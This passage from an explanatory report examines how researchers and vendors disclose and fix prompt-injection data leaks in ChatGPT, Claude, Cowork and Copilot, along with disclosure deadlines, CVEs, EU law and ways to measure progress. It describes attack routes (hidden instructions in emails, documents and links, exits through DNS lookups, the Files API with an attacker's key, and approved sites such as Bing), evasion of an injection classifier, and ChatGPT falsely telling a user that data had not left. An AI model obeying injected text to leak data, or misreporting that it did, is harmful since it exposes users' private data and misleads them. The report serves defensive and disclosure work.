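Vendors can also ask the researcher to test the fix before closing a report. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August without telling Radware. If OpenAI had invited Radware's researchers to attack the fix then, they might have found the one-address-per-letter route weeks sooner. The vendor only needs to tell the researcher that the fix is live and which version includes it, not how it works.

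The tests are also useful after the fix ships. Vendors often replace the models behind their assistants, and a new model may follow malicious instructions in an email that the old one ignored. Engineers may also add a feature that opens web pages without using the link check. Running the saved attacks before each release would catch many of these problems.

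## Publishing the finding and settling disagreements

After a fix passes its retest, the researcher and the vendor still have to settle when to publish, how much detail to give, whom to credit and whether the flaw gets a CVE number. Marta's bank details may have leaked from her mailbox months before the repair, and she will see no update notice because the vendor makes the fix on its own servers. The researcher and the vendor may also disagree about whether there is a flaw at all.

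### Why fixed deadlines fit badly

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) publishes 45 days after the initial report by default, with or without a fix. Rehberger's 90 or 120 days are therefore fairly ordinary.

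These periods suit software that a vendor can repair completely and users then have to update. Everyone using a hosted assistant gets the repair at once, so the extra 30 days do little. The larger problem is that a complete repair may not exist. In 2026 the researcher Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a document could make Copilot for Word copy them into the next document it helped to write, which then infected others. According to Willison, Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem, and by late July it still had no mitigation that covered the whole class of attack.

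Another 90 days would probably have achieved little. If the researcher publishes at the deadline, attackers learn about an attack that still works. Waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing, and users would go on trusting documents they should not.

Researchers and companies would do better to set separate publication dates for the two parts of a leak. The channel that carries the data out is ordinary software, and 90 days is generous for closing it. No one can set a date for fixing the model's tendency to obey hidden text, so the two sides could agree to publish a general description once the channel is closed. They should also agree on what would justify publishing sooner, such as signs that criminals are using the attack or a new product from the same vendor with the same flaw.

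### Three cases at different stages of repair

The state of the repair varied widely among three leaks that became public between October 2025 and March 2026. The table lists the last leak twice because it reappeared in a second product.

| Leak | Published | Repair at that point |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's code container, through domain lookups | 30 March 2026 | Complete since 20 February 2026 |
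| Claude.ai, through a chain of three flaws | 18 March 2026 | One flaw of the three |
| Claude's code sandbox, through the Files API | By 30 October 2025 | None |
| Claude Cowork, through the Files API | 14 January 2026 | None |

The ChatGPT leak is the simplest. ChatGPT runs code in a container that cannot open internet connections. But Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how the container could still look up domain names through DNS, the system that turns a site's name into a numeric address. Whoever controls a domain can see the lookups for names under it, so code in the container could send data out by looking up invented names that contained pieces of it. The attacker's replies came back the same way, which let the attacker run commands in the container.

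The hostile text could come from a website offering "productivity" prompts for people to paste, or from a custom version of ChatGPT built by the attacker. In the demonstration, a custom "personal doctor" sent out a patient's name and medical assessment. When the user asked, ChatGPT replied that the data had not gone anywhere.

Check Point published 38 days after the fix, so it could explain the mechanism fully without helping anyone use it. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Check Point's post doesn't say when it reported the flaw to OpenAI, so readers can't tell how long the fix took. In September 2026, Check Point Research published its findings on another ChatGPT leak, between accounts.

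Oasis Security, which sells tools for controlling what AI agents can access, published while the repairs were still under way. Luz (2026), in *Claudy Day*, describes three flaws:

- A link could open a new Claude chat with a prompt already typed in, and that prompt could contain instructions that the user couldn't see.
- Claude's code sandbox could upload files to an attacker's Anthropic account.
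- Addresses on claude.com could forward visitors to any other site. Google Ads checks only the host name, so an attacker could buy an ad that displayed a genuine Claude address.

By 18 March Anthropic had fixed the hidden-instructions flaw. Luz's article, updated on 27 May, still described fixes for the other two flaws as in progress. A later report on Claude Desktop, Oasis Security's *PromptFiction*, reports that Anthropic has since dealt with the forwarding trick but doesn't mention a fix for the upload route.

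Anthropic's first fix closed one way of getting malicious instructions into Claude but left open the upload route for taking data out. An attacker could still have used that route by planting the instructions in a document instead of a link. The OECD's *Claude AI Vulnerabilities Enable Silent Data Theft and Malicious Redirects* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, reports that Anthropic patched "the main flaw", which is too reassuring. Oasis's decision to publish did limited harm, though, because the upload route had been public since October.

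### The Files API dispute

Johann Rehberger discovered that route. By default, Claude's code sandbox could contact only a short list of sites, most of them for downloading software packages. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, he writes that he stopped at the first entry on the list, api.anthropic.com, which programs use to reach Anthropic's services. One of those services, the Files API, stores uploaded files in the account whose key is sent with the request.

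A hostile document could tell Claude to write the user's last conversation to a file and upload it with the attacker's key, which put the file in the attacker's account. Each upload could be up to 30 MB. The sandbox contacted only a site on its approved list.

Rehberger reported this through HackerOne on 25 October 2025. An hour later the program closed the report as "explicitly out of scope", calling it a model safety issue. He disagreed because the weakness lay in the default network settings: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." He then published the finding. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic told him after publication that such leaks were in scope. In his post, he dates the change to 30 October and gives Anthropic's explanation, a "process hiccup" that it said it would work on.

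The reversal settled which reports the program accepts, but it didn't fix the leak. Techzine reports that Anthropic called closing the report a mistake but added that it had already documented the situation publicly. The second point is only partly convincing. Anthropic's documentation did warn that Claude could be tricked into sending information to third parties, and it told users to watch Claude and stop it if it behaved unexpectedly. But a user who had chosen the "package managers only" setting had little reason to suspect that data could leave through Anthropic's own address.

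On 12 January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that works on files in a folder on the user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the same upload route worked in Cowork. PromptArmor hid the instructions in a Word document that looked like a ready-made "skill" for analyzing property files, and Cowork uploaded a loan estimate without asking the user for approval. PromptArmor credits Rehberger with finding the route and says Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

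Anthropic reacted faster this time. In *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Apostol (2026) reported on 16 January that the company planned to change Cowork's virtual machine, the isolated, simulated computer where Cowork runs code.

Anthropic later explained the repair in *How we contain Claude across products*, an undated engineering post that was online by 27 May. A small program inside the virtual machine now intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry the machine's own session token, so it rejects an attacker's key. The program has to run inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Rehberger had proposed much the same fix in October, suggesting that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

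The post classifies the leak as a risk that Anthropic missed. The engineers had thought of the approved list as a set of safe destinations, but it also granted every function available at those destinations. That is a candid and useful account of the design error. But Rehberger had reported the route eleven weeks before Cowork launched, so at least part of the failure was that a report about one product did not prevent the same hole in the next. The post describes the repair only for Cowork, and neither Anthropic's account nor Oasis's makes clear whether the sandbox in Claude.ai got an equivalent one.

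### Publishing flaws that are still open

Rehberger had already tried to put pressure on the whole industry by publishing. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts that he released in August 2025, covering products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft's GitHub and several smaller companies. Twelve of the titles mention a data leak. In Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), he writes that he first reported the vulnerabilities in every coding agent to its vendor. Many vendors fixed theirs quickly, some within days, while others ignored the reports for months and a few stopped answering. The project's website, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), states that the project aims to expose unresponsive vendors to encourage accountability.

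The strongest reason for publishing an unfixed flaw is that users can sometimes protect themselves. Claude users who read Rehberger's post, for example, could turn off network access. PromptArmor also argued that because Anthropic had told Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions, those users needed to see what one looked like.

Publication also seems to prompt vendors to act. Anthropic changed its ruling on the October report within days of the post, and announced changes to Cowork within two days of PromptArmor's demonstration. The timing doesn't prove that publicity was the cause. Anthropic might have noticed its mistake anyway, and a leak in a new mass-market product was bound to get attention.

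However, an attacker needs much less skill to use a published route than to find one. Marta can't patch a hosted assistant and probably doesn't read security blogs, so she bears the risk without seeing the warning. Companies like PromptArmor and Oasis also sell protection against the attacks they publish, which gives them a reason to publish sooner and more dramatically than users need. Their findings can still be correct, but this incentive is a good reason to check whether a post contains advice an ordinary user could follow.

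Researchers often compromise by describing an attack but withholding the hostile text. Rehberger described the route but not the exact wording, which had taken him a long time to make reliable. This gave limited protection, because the route is most of what an attacker needs for a leak like this one. PromptArmor had a working version in a different product eleven weeks later.

On balance, publishing is justified when users can act on the information and the vendor has either refused to treat the problem as a flaw or let an agreed date pass without a plan. If the vendor is visibly working on a repair and users have no defense, waiting a few more weeks usually serves users better. Rehberger's October post was mostly justified, because his report had been closed and he had no repair to wait for. He might still have lost little by warning Anthropic that he would publish in two weeks unless it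 reconsidered. But the flaw was still unfixed in January, so the extra two weeks would have protected nobody unless Anthropic had moved much faster than it did.

### Detail, credit and CVE numbers

Once the channel is closed, there is little reason to withhold how the attack worked, and other vendors need that information to check their own products. A useful post includes the main facts from the original report, the dates of the report and the repair, and whether the researcher has tested the repair. While any part remains open, the post should leave out the working attack text and tell users which setting reduces the risk. The researcher should also update the post when the status changes. Oasis's March article still lists two flaws as "currently being addressed", although Oasis has since reported that one of them is closed.

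Credit gets complicated when several people find the same flaw. Oasis's Claude Desktop report describes a link that opened the app and submitted an attacker's prompt without the user pressing Enter. Oasis acknowledges that another researcher had independently reported this to Anthropic and doesn't claim sole discovery. It says it published with Anthropic's permission, understanding that the other researcher did not intend to publish. That is a fair way to handle a duplicate. Vendors can help by asking earlier reporters whether they want to be named before letting someone else publish.

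Vendors sometimes credit no one by name. Anthropic's engineering post attributes the Cowork finding to "a third-party disclosure" and thanks outside reporters as a group, without naming PromptArmor or Rehberger. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem, so Check Point is credited with an independent discovery but, by OpenAI's account, not the first. Researchers who depend on public credit for their next job should ask in their first email how the vendor will name them.

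CVE numbers were designed mainly for software that customers install. An administrator looks up the number and checks whether their company has the repaired version. Claude Desktop fits this pattern, and Oasis tells users to run version 1.1.2321, which contains the fix, or a later one. In Rehberger's August list, the only two titles with CVE numbers concern Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, which developers also run on their own machines.

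When a flaw is on the vendor's servers, users have no software version to check. The CVE program's rules still allow the flaw to get a CVE number, with a tag that marks the product as a hosted service, but vendors differ in whether they request one. Microsoft has said since 2024 that it will issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to take any action, and it assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak. The posts about the ChatGPT and Claude.ai leaks contain no CVE numbers.

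Serious flaws in hosted services may still deserve CVE numbers. A company whose staff pasted contracts into ChatGPT in January 2026 might want to know that a leak was open until 20 February, but it currently has to learn this from a security firm's blog. The objection is that the CVE system is already struggling with reports of invented flaws, and numbers that require no action would add to its load. Limiting them to flaws that exposed other people's data would keep the count small. If a vendor refuses to assign a number, the researcher can ask CERT/CC for one.

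Without a published report, users of hosted products hear only what the vendor chooses to tell them. They most need to know when they were exposed and whether anyone exploited the flaw. A vendor that has searched its logs should say what period it searched, because "no evidence of exploitation" could also mean that it kept no records.

### When the vendor says no

A researcher who disagrees with a ruling can take several steps before publishing against the vendor's wishes. Each step takes the dispute further from the staff who made the decision.

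1. **Appeal to the vendor.** The appeal should answer the stated reason and add evidence. For a leak that the vendor has called a model problem, the best evidence is the piece of ordinary software that let the data out, such as an approved address that accepts anybody's key. Microsoft reviews a decision only once, so all the evidence should go into that request.
2. **Ask the bounty platform.** HackerOne and Bugcrowd both have ways for researchers to request help with a stalled or disputed report. The platform can make sure that a person at the vendor reads the report, as Bugcrowd did for Radware, but it can't force a payment or a repair, and the vendor is its paying customer.
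3. **Take the report to a coordinator.** CERT/CC's 45-day default gives the vendor a date that the researcher did not invent. The center takes the cases it considers worth its time, so a minor leak may get no help. In the EU, the national body that coordinates disclosure can do the same job.
4. **Give public notice.** The researcher sends the vendor a draft and a date, corrects any errors it points out, and publishes. The post should include the vendor's reasons for refusing.

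Researchers need to read the program's rules before publishing. A program may forbid publication without permission even after it has rejected the report, and anyone who publishes anyway could lose the reward, their account and the safe harbor. HackerOne's general guidelines have allowed publication as a last resort when a vendor gives no timeline for 180 days, but a program's own rules can be stricter. Researchers who have signed a nondisclosure agreement have the fewest options and may need a lawyer before they do anything beyond appealing.

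When a vendor rules that a report is a known issue, it already agrees about the facts. A researcher appealing the ruling can ask when the vendor will repair the channel and offer to hold publication until that date.

### Flaws shared by several vendors

Some findings affect several competitors at once, so publishing about one company exposes the others. In August 2026, Willison described a paper in which researchers attacked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three companies send customers the model's hidden reasoning in encrypted form, so that the customer's software can return it later in the conversation. The researchers took an encrypted block from a strong model, gave it to a weaker model from the same company, and tricked the weaker model into writing out the contents. This worked because every model in a family used the same key.

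They also found a new form of prompt injection. They got a model to reason about sending data to an outside server, then passed the encrypted reasoning to another model, which was much more likely to follow an instruction that looked like its own thoughts.

All three companies acknowledged the report, and afterwards the researchers could no longer make the attacks work. When a flaw affects several vendors, researchers usually notify them all on the same day and agree on one publication date, because the first vendor to announce a fix shows everyone where to look in the other products. The drawback is that the slowest vendor sets the date. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can help by telling one vendor that the others have finished, without naming them.

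Private reporting only works if the researcher knows which vendors are affected. No one can test every assistant, so the other vendors have to learn of the problem from publication. Rehberger's August 2025 list includes DNS leaks from Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer. About six months later, OpenAI finished closing a DNS leak in ChatGPT's container. OpenAI says it found the problem internally but has not said when, so it is unclear whether the earlier posts prompted it to look. Those posts gave any vendor that runs code for its users a reason to check whether its own sandbox could still look up domain names.

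### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds legal deadlines to these voluntary ones. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of "products with digital elements" have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. They must also inform affected users. Similar duties apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security.

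The Act covers hosted assistants only in part. It applies to software that a company puts on the market, including phone and computer apps, but generally not to services that people use only through a website. A product also includes remote processing if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The Claude and ChatGPT apps can do almost nothing without their vendors' servers, so a server-side leak that affects an app probably counts. The same leak might not count for someone using the assistant in a browser. Courts and regulators have not yet tested this reading.

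The reporting duty would not have covered most of the findings in this section, even if it had applied at the time. The Act requires a report only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, and its recitals exclude flaws found through good-faith testing. The duty therefore doesn't help a researcher whose bug report a vendor has rejected. A larger change comes on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers must have a policy on coordinated disclosure and publish information about the vulnerabilities they have fixed.

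If criminals steal personal data from a hosted assistant, the EU's data protection law applies whether or not there is an app. The company responsible for the data then has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

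## Judging whether the collaboration makes assistants safer

Outsiders have to judge this work mostly from what researchers and vendors publish, which can support opposite conclusions. For example, researchers announced five named leaks in Microsoft's Copilot assistants between June 2025 and December 2026, and Microsoft fixed all of them. A customer could take this as evidence that reporting works or that Copilot keeps leaking.

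### Five measures

| Measure | What it can show | What is public | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fix | How long users stay exposed after a report | Dates for single cases, mostly from researchers | A vendor can patch one route quickly and leave a similar one open |
| Share of reports that lead to a change | Whether outsiders tell the vendor anything useful | One figure from Google, for its first year of AI bounties | A flood of poor reports lowers it, even if the good ones are as good as before |
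| Repeat flaws of one kind | Whether the vendor learns from a report | What outsiders can piece together from published attacks | The count depends on how broadly "one kind" is defined |
| Coverage of products | Which features anyone has tested | Bounty scopes, but rarely what the in-house red team tested | A product can be in scope and attract no testers |
| Cost per valid finding | What the vendor pays for each flaw | Google's yearly totals and a few single rewards | It leaves out staff salaries and researchers' unpaid time |

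None of these measures means much alone. A vendor that rejected most reports would spend little on bounties, and a low cost per finding may only mean the product is easy to break.

Repeat flaws are probably the best test of whether a vendor learns from outside researchers. A vendor can shorten its time to fix by blocking only the reported attack, as OpenAI's first ShadowLeak repair more or less did, but a similar flaw then turns up later. Customers can check for repeats in public posts. They can't check coverage, because only the vendor knows which features its red team has attacked, so a regulator would have to ask.

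The table leaves out the most important number, how many people lost data, because only the vendor's logs could show it. Ravia (2025) writes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak had affected no customers. For the later leaks, the public has at most the researchers' statements that they saw no sign of abuse.

### The Copilot leaks

Copilot Personal in this table is the consumer version of the assistant. ReLeak takes up three rows because it had three separate ways out.

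| Leak | Product | Where the hostile text entered | How the data left | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Image address, passed on by Microsoft Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Link that opens Copilot with a prompt | Copilot's own requests to the attacker's server | August 2025 | January 2026 |
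| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Link that opens the search with a prompt | Image address, passed on by Bing | Not stated | June 2026 |
| CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) | Copilot Personal | Link that opens Copilot with a prompt | Copilot's own request for a web page | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, images (CVE-2026-124115) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Image address, passed on by Bing | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
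| ReLeak, files (CVE-2026-124132) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Link in a generated file, opened by Microsoft's background systems | Same period | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code (CVE-2026-78501) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Code sandbox with a route to the internet | Same period | 17 September 2026 |

EchoLeak took about four months to fix after it was reported, going by news coverage. SiliconANGLE (2025) dates the discovery and report to January, and techwormom.pages.dev, a copy of a news story, dates the fix to May. Reprompt took about five months, going by the dates in The Next Web, and CoSnitch took about eight.

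Microsoft fixed ReLeak faster than CoSnitch. It took between four and seven weeks to fix the code chain, depending on which day Cato reported it, and between 87 and 109 days to fix the Bing chain. That could be progress, or Microsoft may move faster when the victim doesn't have to click. Severity scores don't explain the differences. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* gives CoSnitch, the slowest repair, 8.8 out of 10, while Infosecurity Magazine gives ReLeak's code chain, which Microsoft fixed first, 8.6.

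Severity scores are also easy to misquote. TechRadar reported that SearchLeak scored 10 out of 10. Microsoft rated it "critical", but its record gives a CVSS score of 6.5, the same as Marta's newsletter leak, because the victim has to click.

Microsoft fixed all of these on its own servers, and outsiders know very little about how. The researchers' posts on EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch describe the attacks step by step but not what Microsoft changed.

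### The same weakness or a new feature

Every row involves a model that readily follows instructions in a stranger's text, so repeated failures in the ordinary software around the model are more useful for judging the collaboration. In several places, that software failed in the same way twice.

Microsoft runs a classifier meant to block hostile instructions before the model reads them. EchoLeak's email got past it by addressing the employee and never mentioning an assistant. The email also repeated its instructions under many headings, such as leave of absence, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. About a year and a half later, ReLeak got past the same kind of filter with instructions that, according to Punto Informatico, looked like legitimate requests.

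Copilot accepts links with a question already typed in. These are convenient as bookmarks but can be dangerous when they arrive by email. In the Reprompt attack, the safeguard against leaks checked only Copilot's first request, so the attacker's prompt told Copilot to do everything twice. The Hacker News reports that enterprise customers were safe from that attack. However, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reports that the same kind of link also worked on Enterprise Search, which surprised the Varonis researchers because they expected stricter protections there.

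The overlap with CoSnitch is worse. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the company reported the attack to Microsoft in December 2025, a month before Microsoft patched Reprompt. Both attacks used a link into Copilot Personal and sent the data out through Copilot's own web requests. Microsoft therefore knew about a close relative of Reprompt when it shipped the Reprompt patch, and it took another seven months to finish fixing it. The researchers had asked Copilot why a link could not run a prompt by itself, and in explaining its refusals, Copilot described an undocumented setting that let a link do so.

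Copilot's web page loads images only from a list of approved sites, so an image address pointing at an attacker's server fails. EchoLeak got around this by using a Teams address that fetches any page it is given. Ravia printed the whole list in 2025, and bing.com was one of about 30 different entries. Bing's image search also fetches any address a visitor supplies, and SearchLeak used it a year later. Microsoft patched SearchLeak in June 2026, and within about two months Cato reported that data could leave through Bing in an image address.

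Microsoft's red team could have prevented this in an afternoon by checking whether each entry on the 2025 list fetches pages for outsiders. Taler gives other companies similar advice.

Newer features account for the rest. Copilot can now write Office files and run code, and ReLeak got data out through both. The security company Rubrik had already reported in February 2026 that a document with hidden instructions could break out of Copilot's code sandbox, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*. The sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine it ran on did. Microsoft fixed that flaw in April, and a few months later Cato found another way out of the sandbox. The two flaws may be unrelated in the code, but for customers the sandbox's isolation failed twice in a year.

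### What Google's figures show

Google has published more numbers than most vendors. In its review of 2024, Google counted more than 150 reports and $55,000 in rewards for the first year of its AI bounties, and wrote that one in six had led to "key improvements". That is about 25 improvements, at roughly $2,200 each:

$$\frac{\$55{,}000}{150 \times \tfrac{1}{6}} = \$2{,}200$$

The same review also covers Google's bounty for cloud products, which started in October 2024. Google had triaged over 400 reports in that program, found over 200 distinct vulnerabilities in them and paid over $500,000, or about $2,500 per vulnerability. It therefore paid about the same per useful result in both programs, but received six reports for each useful result in the AI program and two in the cloud program.

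This doesn't prove that AI reports are three times worse. Google doesn't define "key improvements", and a valid report might not lead to one. The other five in six might include duplicates, jailbreaks that the rules excluded, or real flaws that needed only small repairs. The figure is most useful as a baseline, because outsiders could see a trend if Google published it each year.

The later figures so far measure money. Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, and heise reports that $390,000 of that came through the dedicated AI program, which opened only in October. The 2024 review also mentions a live event on AI products that paid $87,000, which brings that year's total to about $142,000. AI rewards therefore grew about sixfold from 2024 to 2025, while Google's rewards overall grew by more than 40%.

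Much of that growth comes from higher rewards per report. Rewards averaged about $2,500 per report at the earlier event and about $5,700 at the Tokyo event in 2025. If all AI rewards rose by that factor, the number of paid reports grew a little under threefold. This estimate is rough because invited experts earn more than the average reporter, and heise's figures don't include a yearly count of AI reports that could replace it. There is also no new figure for the share of reports that led to changes, so the public can't tell whether Google learned more in 2025 from spending far more.

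### Worse products or more people looking

If the number of reported AI flaws doubles next year, readers can't tell from the count alone whether the products got worse or more people looked for flaws.

Microsoft's totals for all its software show the problem on a larger scale. *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) reports the October figure, and *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (Help Net Security, 2026) counts 1,093 for November. The forecast attributes the high numbers to AI tools that find flaws faster than people did. That is plausible, because Google, Mozilla, Adobe and Oracle were also setting records, and their programmers are unlikely to have all gotten worse at the same time. Attackers were already using only one of November's 1,093 flaws. But these totals mostly cover software such as Windows, so they can't settle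 the question for Copilot.

Two teams found all five Copilot leaks in the table. The group now at Cato found EchoLeak and ReLeak, and Varonis found the other three. If either team had studied a different assistant instead, Microsoft's record would look much better, but Copilot would be no safer. Varonis also got Atlassian's assistant to leak data with one click, and The Hacker News lists similar weaknesses in products from Google, Anthropic, Notion, Slack and others. Microsoft also assigns CVE numbers to cloud flaws that some rivals fix without assigning one, which makes its flaws easier to count.

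The other reading also has some merit. Copilot gained new ways to act between 2025 and 2026, and each one could let data leak. A product can become riskier this way even if its engineers are as careful as before.

The evidence is better for Android. In 2024 Google received 8% fewer reports about it, but 2% more critical and high-severity ones, and researchers told Google that the system had become harder to attack. Their complaints make Google's interpretation of the fall convincing, because a fall in reports alone could just mean that researchers had lost interest. The Copilot work has produced no comparable evidence, and ReLeak says Microsoft has made "too little progress" since EchoLeak.

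A vendor could also hold testing effort constant by hiring testers of similar skill for the same number of days each year, giving them the current product, and publishing how many leaks they found and how long it took to find the first one. Contests come close to this, although they usually test a simulation.

#### Estimating what nobody has found

A vendor with an active red team and a bounty program can get more out of its duplicates than a reason to refuse payment. Biologists estimate the fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them, and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for flaws. Say the red team has found 40 leaks, outsiders have reported 15, and 6 are on both lists. The red team had already found 6 of the outsiders' 15, or 40%. If the outsiders' finds are a fair sample of all the leaks, the red team's 40 are also about 40% of the total:

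$$N \approx \frac{40 \times 15}{6} = 100$$

The two groups have found 49 different leaks between them, so about 51 would remain. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws first, which inflates the overlap between their findings. New features also keep introducing leaks.

The trend would still be informative, because if outsiders increasingly report flaws the red team already knows about, easy flaws are running out. Anthropic told Ayush Paul that it already knew about his attack, which by that logic is a mildly good sign about its red team. Vendors have the figures to calculate the overlap and could publish it without describing any flaws.

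### Fixing one flaw at a time

The case against fixing flaws one by one is that the underlying weakness is in the model. OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre both doubt that anyone will fully fix prompt injection, and EchoLeak shows why a filter can't do it. Its email read like the ordinary instructions companies send employees all day, and it was hostile only because an assistant with access to the mailbox read it. On this view, each report removes one example from an endless supply and brings the vendor no closer to a full fix.

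An attacker needs more than a model that obeys injected instructions. SearchLeak depended on a link that could run a prompt, a browser that loaded the image before Microsoft's software had neutralized it, and a Bing service that fetched the attacker's address. Taler writes that all three were necessary, so fixing any one would have stopped the theft.

Both arguments are right about different parts of the attack. A defender can stop a sequence of required steps by breaking any one of them, but has to close every alternative exit. ReLeak's three exits were alternatives, so Bing stayed open for another two months after the sandbox was closed in September.

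Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant has ten possible exits and the vendor has an independent 95% chance of closing each one. The chance that all ten are closed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 20 exits, equally good engineers would have only about a 36% chance of closing them all. Cato's researchers make the same point about Copilot, writing that as it gains ways to act, the old weakness "gains more ways out".

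So closing a channel limits the damage, but a product that keeps adding features can become less safe even if the company fixes every report it receives. The solution is to fix a whole class of flaws rather than a single instance. Ravia compares this to the buffer overflow, an old family of bugs in which a program writes past the end of its memory. Once programmers had identified one variety, the stack overflow, they could build a general protection that stopped most attacks of that kind. He proposes treating EchoLeak's trick as its own variety, in which text from outside the company gets the model to use data from inside it.

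A rule against that combination would have blocked all the email attacks in the table. Like the limits on tools, it would also have blocked legitimate work, such as checking a supplier's emailed invoice against Marta's order.

Rules about how data can leave an assistant inconvenience users less. One rule could bar approved sites from fetching an address that someone else supplies. Another could require the software to clean up an answer before the browser displays any of it. Taler recommends this second rule, which would have stopped SearchLeak at its second step. Engineers can enforce both in ordinary code, and a red team can test both in every product at once.

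We should find out fairly soon whether Microsoft now works this way, since researchers will certainly keep attacking Copilot. If the next leak uses a feature that didn't exist in 2026, that is a risk that comes with building new things. If it goes through another approved Microsoft service that fetches pages for strangers, Microsoft will have kept fixing these services one at a time despite having the list of approved services and three worked examples.
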